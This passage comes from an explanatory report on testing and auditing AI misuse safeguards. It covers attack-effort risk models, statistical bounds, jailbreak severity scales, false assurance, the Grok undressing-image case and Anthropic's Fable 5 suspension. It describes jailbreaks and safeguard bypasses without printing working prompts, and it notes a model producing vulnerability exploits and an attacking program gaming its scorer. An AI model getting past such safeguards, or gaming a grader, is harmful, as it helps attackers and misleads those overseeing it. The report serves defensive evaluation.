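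5. Repeat the tests after every change, such as a new model version, language, tool or blocking threshold. A fixed set of attacks is useful here, because rerunning old bypasses shows whether a change has reopened one.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, is useful for the fourth step because it pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart. Pairs like these are good for comparing two versions of a filter, but they probably exaggerate how often ordinary customers get refusals, since most customers never ask anything so similar to a harmful request. The provider therefore also needs to measure the refusal rate on real traffic.

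Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled on average than the attackers described in the requirement and have at least the same resources. They assume a novice attacker has at most $30,000. The testers should know about the safeguards and earn large sums for getting past them, but they shouldn't own shares in the company. The developer also shouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' prompts, except through the same patching it does in deployment, because the safeguards may otherwise become fitted to those testers' habits.

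A small company can start by having its own engineers test its defences, because the people who built a defence are often well placed to find its weak points. It can then pay outsiders to look for more. The $20,000 contest attracted hundreds of participants, though prizes are rising. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

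Testing has to continue after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks and buy them if an attacker could afford to. Some people who find a jailbreak would report it without payment if they could do so safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. At very little cost, the example provider could publish a reporting address and promise not to ban people who use it in good faith.

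### From testers' hours to residual risk

Tests like these measure how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one system and over seven hours in a later one, but that increase alone doesn't show whether the later system is safe enough to sell.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case tries to link safeguard test results to deployment decisions. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several ways to do this.

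The developer first records how many of the set requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes. Each answer counts for between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The developer then adds time for bans and combines the testers' records into a curve, E(r), which gives the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

Experts on the threat then estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time spent, both with no assistant and with an unprotected one. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unprotected assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with the protected one. The attacker gets the same help in the end, so the chance of success is the same but arrives later:

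p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with the unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) is the chance with the protected one. The safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up before they succeed. The developer averages the chance of success over the time that different attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage, as in the simpler estimate earlier. The residual risk is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the assistant.

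Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt, that a success does $1 billion of damage, and that testers spent two days evading the safeguards for every day of useful work. An attacker with 90 days then gets only 30 days' worth of help. The other inputs in this table are invented too:

| Days the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance with no assistant | With unprotected assistant | With protected assistant |
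|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 |
| 90 | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 270 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| **Expected damage a year** | | **$1.3m** | **$19m** | **$3.5m** |

The assistant adds $17.7 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $2.2 million with them, so the safeguards remove about 88 per cent of the added risk. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) drops to almost zero and the added risk returns to $17.7 million a year until the provider fixes the jailbreak.

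The same reasoning applies to AISI's seven hours. If one jailbreak works for every request, an attacker as skilled as AISI's expert loses less than one working day out of 30 finding it, and the safeguards hardly matter. If a novice needs 20 times as long, the search takes 140 hours, or more than 17 eight-hour days, and many would give up. Fast repairs also help because they force attackers to keep searching. The developer in the safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks. A provider that takes a month to retrain a filter can't count on repairs to do this.

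Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that time is the only obstacle and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without the safeguards. They admit that some assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of overstating the risk. The inputs that most affect the result may have nothing to do with the safeguards. For example, red-teaming cannot measure the share of attackers who would spend 270 days, but increasing that share from 10 to 20 per cent, with correspondingly fewer stopping at 30 days, raises the added damage from $2.2 million to $3.2 million.

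### What a clean result proves

If testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on their success rate is the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
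| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 50 test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 6 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that wants to rule out success by persistent attackers needs to run far more test attempts than it expects any one attacker to make.

The attempts also have to be independent, and they rarely are. If five testers each try ten variations on one idea, the fifty attempts may be little more informative than five independent ones, for which the upper bound is 45 per cent.

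More seriously, the bound applies only to attackers like those in the test. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed in all 80 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3.7 per cent on its success rate. The adaptive attack then succeeded in 75 per cent of the same scenarios. The 3.7 per cent bound was statistically sound, but only for an attacker who never changes method. FAR.AI's $14,200 price for the models it couldn't break has the same limitation.

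When Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026, it reported that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. That is a reason to run longer tests, but iAfrica gives no figures to indicate how long they should be.

In the tracker's figures, prompt injection succeeds against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16 per cent, and 100 attacks would succeed at least once about 14 per cent of the time. The true figure for 100 attacks could be lower if a few scenarios are easy and the rest nearly impossible, or higher if attackers learn as they go.

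### Errors by automated graders

A language model usually decides whether each attack worked, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. Attackers can exploit the grader's mistakes, sometimes without meaning to. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program learned to get high scores from the automatic scorer without achieving anything useful, so the team checked all its reported attacks by hand. The automatic check in the human contest was also sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals.

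The provider can correct for a grader's errors if it knows how common they are. Let s be the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes, f the share of failures that it counts as successes, and q the success rate it reports. The true rate is then (q − f)/(s − f). For FAR.AI's graders, s was about 0.76 and f about 0.02. A reported rate of 40 per cent would mean a true rate of about 51 per cent, but a reported rate of 2 per cent could consist entirely of errors.

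Finding no successes is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some. If it recognises only 76 per cent of successes, the upper bound on the success rate after 50 apparent failures is about 7.7 per cent instead of 5.8 per cent. People should read every apparent success and a random sample of the failures. In a test of 50 attempts, they can read them all.

### Rating a bypass

Once testers find a way past the safeguards, the provider has to decide how urgent it is. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, whose final ratings run from low to critical. Tom's Hardware observes that the two are strikingly similar.

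| Dimension | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's draft, scored 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Up to 4, for expert-level output with severe consequences | 3 if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability | 3 if it works unchanged on at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
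| Ease of discovery | Full score if the technique is public, 0 if it takes months of specialist work | 3 if anyone can look it up, 0 if finding it needs great expense or special access |

Capability gain, which counts only what existing tools can't already do, is decisive in both Anthropic's scoring and the Forum's draft. If the gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and assigns CJS-0. In the Forum's draft, the gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating.

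Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Now suppose that a contractor with a privileged test account finds a jailbreak for the example provider's model after three expensive weeks. The model then discovers new software flaws and writes malware as well as it would without safeguards, which no other available tool can do. A novice who had the jailbreak could use it with almost no effort. On the Forum's dimensions, the scores would change over time:

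| Moment | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of use | Ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor reports it in confidence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone publishes it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A free model offers the same help | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the second moment the jailbreak gets the highest score on every dimension. At the third it would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, although the provider's model behaves as before. The provider should therefore re-rate its open bypasses whenever a capable new model appears.

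The rule sensibly directs a small staff to the bypasses that give attackers something new. But it counts other companies' models with weaker safeguards among the tools already available. If three companies share a weakness, each could rate its own bypass zero because the other two offer the same help, and none would treat the repair as urgent. The Forum says that a zero rating doesn't make a jailbreak harmless and that ordinary policies should still deal with it. The provider could still repair such a bypass when doing so takes little work, since the fix would at least inconvenience opportunists.

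On Anthropic's scale, the calculated level is a minimum. A reviewer may raise it, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one. The reviewer may not lower it, which guards against a team understating the severity of its own bypass.

Both scales are drafts. The Forum is taking comments on its version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Both scales also concern cyberattacks, a point Kumari makes about the Forum's framework in *Explained*. The example provider could use the four dimensions for biology, but it would need biologists to judge the capability gain.

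### What current tests leave out

For biology, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false positive rates.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
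3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as the model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead the developer to reassess and update its safeguards.
6. Offer trusted access to vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
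7. Add other oversight wherever the developer relaxes restrictions on the model for those researchers.

The second recommendation would fill a gap in many published results. A bypass that leaves the model confused is much less dangerous than one that leaves it fully capable, but a success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

GovAI also finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave gaps elsewhere, including in access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a framework that would combine results for all the parts into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. Until such a framework exists, providers with weak filters will rely mainly on the controls that published tests cover least.

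The example provider can test those controls itself. It could open 20 accounts that behave like attackers, each sending 100 queries on a forbidden subject, and tell only one manager. It would count how many accounts the monitors flagged and the reviewers paused before the last query. It could also send a large file of random data out of the servers that hold the weights, to see whether the cap stops it and how long security staff take to notice. These exercises cost little, and they test the people as well as the software. Catching all 20 accounts would still be only modest evidence, because the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of similar accounts that escape would be 14 per cent.

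## Recognising false assurance

A safeguard can do well in all these tests and still leave the example provider with more risk than before, because people change their behaviour once it is in place. False assurance occurs when people trust a safeguard more than the evidence supports and, as a result, make decisions that raise risk.

### When a working safeguard raises risk

If a safeguard blocks a share b of attacks but its presence multiplies exposure (the harm attackers would do if nothing blocked them) by k, the new risk is k(1 − b) times the old one. Risk therefore rises when k(1 − b) is above 1. Suppose a filter blocks 60 per cent of attacks and the provider, reassured by it, triples access to the dangerous capability. If attacks grow in proportion to access, the new risk is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the old one, even though the filter works as intended.

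A safeguard no longer reduces overall risk once exposure has grown by a factor k of 1/(1 − b), where b is the share of misuse it blocks. A 60 per cent filter can offset a 2.5-fold increase in exposure, a 90 per cent filter a tenfold increase, and a 20 per cent filter only a 1.25-fold increase. Suppose a provider adds a 60 per cent filter that it thinks blocks 90 per cent, and then triples access. It will expect risk to fall to 0.3 times the old level, but risk will rise to 1.2 times that level, four times what it expected. Tests with fixed attacks often produce errors of this size.

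The result is worse if the extra access is to a product the filter covers poorly. Suppose the provider triples exposure by launching its agent product, where the same filter blocks only 20 per cent of attacks. The original exposure contributes 0.4 and the new exposure contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so risk doubles from 1 to 2.

Only growth that the safeguard causes counts towards k. If access would have doubled anyway, the filter accounts for a factor of 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.4 gives 0.6, which is below 1, so the provider is better off with the filter. Nobody can observe how much access would have grown without the filter, so the best evidence is usually what people wrote when they decided to expand access.

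Tripling access may be the right decision, since honest users benefit from it. If a limited release brings benefits of 40 and harm of 20, the expanded release with the filter might bring benefits of 120 and harm of 24. But the provider should decide knowing that the harm will be 24, not the 6 it would expect from a 90 per cent filter.

### How much people compensate

Road safety researchers call this kind of response risk compensation, meaning that people who feel safer take more risks. Norman (2004) states in *With safety and security, more can be less* that people drive faster once their cars have seat belts, but gives no evidence. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for a large effect. He argued that drivers' responses had cancelled out the benefit of US car safety rules, and that the rules may have saved some people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

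Later evidence on seat belts is less dramatic. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use and road deaths across US states. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. This is what we would expect from the condition above. The US government usually estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45 per cent, so people who wear one would need to have about 80 per cent more serious crashes to lose the benefit, which is more than driving slightly faster would cause.

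A seat belt does not protect pedestrians, so if belted drivers go faster, pedestrians are only in more danger. The example provider could create a similar problem if it opened its model to more people because it had a biology filter. The filter does not stop fraud, so fraud would grow in proportion to access.

The road evidence is a good reason not to assume that every safeguard backfires, but it is a much weaker guide to how large k can be for a company. Drivers change their habits slowly and slightly, whereas a provider can triple access in an afternoon and may have built the filter so that it could.

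### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation. Overcompensation is the response already described, in which managers take on riskier work because they feel well protected. Common-mode error and shirking make the protection itself worse.

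A common-mode error is a fault in one component that disables all of them. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains Sagan's point with aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but a fire in either can bring the plane down. If each engine has a 1 per cent chance of stopping and a 0.02 per cent chance of a fatal fire, the risk of a crash is about 1.02 per cent with one engine, 0.05 per cent with two and 0.06 per cent with three, so three engines are more dangerous than two.

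Hiring more guards increases the risk of an insider, since any new recruit might be working for the attackers. The example provider should worry about the same thing when it adds security software to the servers that hold the model's weights, because each program with permission to inspect those servers gives a thief another way to reach the weights.

Shirking happens when people do a job less carefully because they expect others to do it too. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, examines the numbers. In Sagan's example, one guard alone is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compares this with two milder assumptions, in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. If guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them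 stops an attack is:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping. Bunn points out that there is no public data on which assumption is closest to reality, but he finds Sagan's implausible because many experienced organisations use large guard forces. He also lists ways in which numbers help. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. He describes Sagan's article as a warning and notes that Sagan doesn't recommend against hiring more guards.

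Bunn adds that when sites hire guards in a hurry, the existing guards work longer hours and get tired, while the new ones get weaker background checks and less training. Interviews suggested that this was happening at some US nuclear plants after 2001. A small company that doubles its team of reviewers in the month before a launch could easily have the same problems.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms. Common-mode error was the only one that by itself made security fall as managers added guards. Shirking alone wasted guards, and it made common-mode error worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reverse the gains from adding guards, partly because the simulated managers cut back their risky work when they saw security fall, but it kept the system close to the point where an infiltrator could cause it to fail.

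The simulation uses invented numbers. For example, a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 per cent, so enough extra guards will always make up for shirking. Still, the result on overcompensation is useful to an AI provider because it depends on managers noticing the problem. If the example provider's monitor misses most misuse, its managers will see few alerts and have no reason to cut back. In the simulation, security recovered when managers got better at supervising guards and also hired more of them.

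### What it looks like inside a company

False assurance arises most directly when a release depends on a stopgap. For example, a product team might want to sell an agent to thousands of new businesses and cite a topic filter added last month as the reason this is safe. The visible sign is a release memo that names the filter but omits the share of attacks it misses and which attackers that figure covers.

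Relying on a safeguard is reasonable if the evidence is as strong as the claim. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 relied heavily on its classifiers, and FAR.AI's later tests found no universal jailbreak. But SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker claimed soon after the launch to have broken the model. Anthropic replied that he had only got past the model's conversational refusals, which are known to be weak, and that the separate classifiers still worked. It also said that some of his examples didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. That may be correct, but Anthropic was judging its own product. A provider will be more credible in such a dispute if it defined a bypass in writing before the launch.

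Shirking between teams is harder to see because each team's behaviour looks sensible. The training team relaxes the model's refusals because there is a filter. The filter team leaves borderline requests to the account monitor, and the monitoring team assumes that the model refuses the worst ones. An auditor can spot this when each team's documents cite another team's check as the reason for not doing more. Norman suspects that something similar happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He doesn't prove that fewer reviewers would have found the fault, but a provider shouldn't take a long list of signatures as evidence that anyone looked closely.

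Reviewers also stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false, as will be the case at the example provider's volumes. Falling review times are one sign of this, but a better test is to plant known harmful conversations in the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 19 out of 20 in the first month and 11 out of 20 in the sixth, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of attacks, the share of attacks the provider stops has dropped from 57 to 33 per cent. For a provider that doubled access when it installed the monitor, risk would have risen, without any new decision, from 0.86 to 1.34 times its original level.

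A temporary measure can raise risk if it delays a permanent one. Suppose misuse causes 10 units of harm a month, and a classifier that blocks 95 per cent of it would take six months to build. Without a stopgap, the provider would suffer 60 units of harm during those six months and 9 over the next 18, for a two-year total of 69. Now suppose the provider starts with a filter that blocks 60 per cent, and managers feel less urgency and keep moving the engineers to other work. If the classifier is not finished within the two years, harm continues at 4 units a month and totals 96. Signs that a stopgap has lasted too long include an end date that has passed or was never set, an owner who has left the company, and a latest test result that is older than the current model.

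Finally, a safeguard may block defenders while determined attackers get through. The Spokesman-Review reported that the security firm LayerX bypassed Claude's safeguards against hacking with a few straightforward sentences, and that the weakness was still open weeks after LayerX told Anthropic. Closing it might have stopped some attackers but could also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. A team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 getting harmful answers from six models.

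A filter raises total harm when it prevents less harm by blocking attackers than it allows by blocking defenders, even if access stays the same. If attackers do 100 units of harm with the model and defenders prevent 50 with it, a filter that blocks 10 per cent of the attackers' work and 40 per cent of the defenders' work avoids 10 units of harm and allows 20. The provider can look for this by comparing how often testers get past the filter with how often it refuses known security firms.

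Defenders who get refusals may also switch to other models. Norman calls this the "Dedicated Worker problem" and gives the example of staff who prop open locked doors with waste baskets so they can do their jobs. A security engineer whom the filter keeps blocking might move to an unmonitored open-weight model.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows how far a restriction can differ from people's impression of it. Grok is built into X, Elon Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use it to make real people appear undressed in photos. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January and found that 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Of these images, 81 per cent showed people presenting as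 women, and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

On 9 January, Grok began telling users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Many outlets reported this as fact. For example, *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) said that only users who had provided full account and payment details could now use the feature.

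When journalists tested X's paywall on Grok, they found that free users could still edit and create images, including sexual ones (The Verge, 2026). Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* confirmed that free users could still edit images, and concluded that X had apparently limited only requests made by replying to Grok. Reuters reported the same day that the separate Grok app also still generated images without a subscription.

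The limit noticeably reduced the number of explicit deepfakes coming from Grok, which mattered to women whose photos strangers had been altering in public replies. But the drop in visible images may overstate the total drop, because outsiders couldn't count what people made privately. Subscribers could also carry on as before.

X announced stronger measures on 14 January. It said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that these applied to all users, including subscribers. It now described the limit to paying users as an "extra layer of protection", according to *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). X also promised to block users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes wherever this was illegal.

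The tests that followed bear on different parts of the announcement:

- The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still edit images. This contradicted the claim about paying users, but the newspaper didn't say that it had got Grok to undress anyone.
- TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that people could easily get around the new technical block, without giving a success rate.
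- Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This is the most serious result because it concerns the harm itself.

None of these tests shows what share of requests the technical block stopped. It may have stopped most casual ones, which would have been a large improvement on the first limit. The regional block has a more basic weakness. It depends on the user's location, so it can't protect a woman in a country with the block from a user in a country without it.

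The restrictions didn't end regulators' scrutiny. The UK's regulator, Ofcom, had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January, three days after the first limit, Ofcom opened a formal investigation (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It is examining, among other duties, whether X met its duty to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service, which is roughly when a provider ought to estimate k. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether, and the EU and California opened their own investigations.

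By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. It had also found another restriction that didn't work as described. In certain circumstances, accounts that hadn't passed X's age check could still access some of the pornography behind it. X then changed its service. In December, Vergnolle called the European Commission's own investigation a "critical stress test" of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

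The January restrictions probably reduced risk, since there is no sign that they led X to give more people access to image editing. The false assurance came from what people believed about the restrictions. Someone who read on 9 January that free users could no longer edit images might have stopped checking whether strangers were altering her photos, or stopped pressing X to do more.

### The case for keeping a weak control

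Much of this criticism is about a provider's claims, which are easy to change. A weak control need not mislead anyone if its label is accurate. The example provider could give a manager little excuse for tripling access by writing: "This filter stops most people who ask plainly in English. We expect a determined person to get past it within an hour. Nobody may cite it as a reason to widen access."

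Removing the control could also do harm. Most people who would misuse an image editor are not experts, and many will give up at the first refusal. If the provider that tripled access behind a 60 per cent filter removed the filter and changed nothing else, its risk would rise from 1.2 to 3 times the original level. If it kept the filter and restored the old limits on access, risk would fall to 0.4 times that level. So when people trust a safeguard too much, the provider should usually keep it running and either correct the claim or reduce the exposure.

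Labels can lose important details when people summarise them. An engineer's note that a filter "blocks 60 per cent of direct English requests" can become "harmful requests blocked" on a slide for the board. A detailed public label might also help attackers choose how to attack, so the provider can give the full description to its managers, auditors and regulators, and publish a shorter one that is still true. Labels plausibly help, but only if people read them and act on them, which an auditor has to check.

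### Questions for an auditor

The auditor should ask for documents and demonstrations as well as answers, because a team with false assurance will sincerely say that its safeguards work.

| Question | Suggests an honest stopgap | Suggests false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company expand or relax after installing the safeguard, and why? | Nothing, or an expansion that its records justify on other grounds | New users, tools or markets, with the safeguard as the reason |
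| What share of attacks did the decision-makers think it blocked? | A range, from attackers who adapted to the deployed product | No figure, or one from a fixed set of old attacks |
| What would the company do today if the safeguard stopped working? | Cut access, by a method that staff have practised | Nothing different, or nobody knows |
| What does each team check for itself? | Each team shows its own recent results | Each team points to another |
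| Do reviewers catch harmful cases that someone has secretly planted? | Yes, at a steady rate | Nobody has tried, or the rate is falling |
| Who is replacing it, and by when? | A named person with staff and a date | The date has passed, or the staff have moved |
| Whom does it stop? | Mostly casual misusers, with a way through for known defenders | Many defenders, while paid testers still succeed |
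| Can an outsider with a free account disprove the public description in an hour? | No, on any product or route | Yes |

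## Deciding to deploy, repair or withdraw, and setting an end date

Even when a label accurately describes what a weak safeguard does, someone has to decide whether it may stand in for a stronger one, what to do when an attacker gets past it, and when to withdraw it. Companies that handle payment cards already have written rules for accepting a substitute safeguard.

### What a substitute has to achieve

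A shop that can't meet one of the card industry's security requirements may use a compensating control instead, if it documents a legitimate technical or business reason. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) sets the tests that the control has to pass. For the example provider, which lacks a trained classifier for biology, they might work like this:

| Test in the card standard | What it would mean for the provider |
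|---|---|
| Match the intent and rigour of the original requirement | The substitute has to stop people getting help with weapons. Logging their questions isn't enough |
| Give a similar level of defence | If the classifier would stop 95 per cent of attacks, a filter that stops 60 per cent fails |
| Go beyond what the company already has to do | The refusals it trains into every model don't count |
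| Cover the extra risk from missing the requirement | If people read conversations because no classifier exists, the provider also has to protect users' privacy |
| Work now and in future | Careful reviews this month don't make up for months when nobody read the flags |

The standard gives an example of a substitute that addresses the wrong risk. It requires companies to encrypt certain administrators' passwords so that nobody can read them in transit. A company that can't encrypt them isn't allowed to use complex passwords and lockouts after failed logins instead, because neither stops someone from intercepting a password. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it used a limit on new accounts to protect against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

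Several modest measures can be enough when combined. For example, if a vendor hasn't yet fixed a flaw that attackers can reach over a network, the standard suggests isolating part of the network, letting only the necessary devices connect, and monitoring all traffic to the vulnerable point.

An assessor must recheck each compensating control every year. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, an assessor who helped design or install a control may not assess it. In a small company, this rule excludes the two or three people who know the filter best, so the example provider would probably have to pay an outsider.

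The US government's similar definition, in NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls*, requires the substitute to provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Most safeguards a small provider can afford don't meet that standard by themselves, but the provider can sometimes make up the difference by reducing exposure. A classifier that is 95 per cent effective leaves 5 per cent of the original risk. A filter that is 60 per cent effective leaves 40 per cent, so the provider would have to cut exposure to an eighth to match the classifier, perhaps by answering detailed biology questions only for vetted customers. Turning away seven in eight customers at random wouldn't be reliable, since a determined attacker would find a way to be accepted.

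If the provider can't cut exposure that far, its filter isn't a compensating control. The filter may still be worth deploying, but the provider would be accepting more risk than its own standard allows. A named person should approve that risk for a limited time.

### A clause without a deadline

Anthropic once had a rule of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't install them immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but gave "the same level of assurance". The policy's examples included blocking answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject, making the monitors more sensitive, and moving the weights to an isolated network.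 If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights.

Anthropic first published the clause in October 2024, and a critic soon objected that it could let the company run such a model on interim measures more or less indefinitely. The clause set no deadline, and the policy didn't cover what would happen if the full standard proved unachievable.

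The missing deadline alone isn't a serious fault, because a substitute that is as good as the original does no harm by staying in place. Compensating controls in the card industry have no end date either. The weakness was in how Anthropic decided whether the interim safeguards were as good as the full ASL-3 ones. The two executives made that judgement and shared their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. A chief executive whose company earns money from the model has an obvious reason to find the substitute adequate. The policy also required Anthropic to re-approve the full safeguards at least once a year, but set no such review for the interim ones.

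Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, explains that the company kept its existing protections but dropped language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. The new policy relies on published goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic might not have kept. They still object that the company largely evaluates itself.

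The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no interim-measures clause. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to track and report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next Risk Report. It also promises "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but this doesn't cover temporary ones. The reports come out every three to six months, so a protection could lapse for most of that time before outsiders learned of it. But the lapse would be reported publicly, whereas the older interim-measures clause required Anthropic to tell only its board and the Trust.

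The change log in Anthropic (2026) lists smaller revisions in between. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of them restored the requirement that a substitute be as good as the original.

Williams and Freund also noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the earlier policy had listed only as a capability to keep assessing. Version 3.0 therefore had no threshold for the kind of misuse that led to Anthropic's best models going offline four months later.

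### Nineteen days without Fable 5

- **9 June 2026.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers set to block many harmless security requests as well as harmful ones.
- **12 June.** At 5:21 in the afternoon, Eastern time, Anthropic received the US government's order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
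- **26 June.** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had reviewed the safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.
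- **1 July.** Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests now went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

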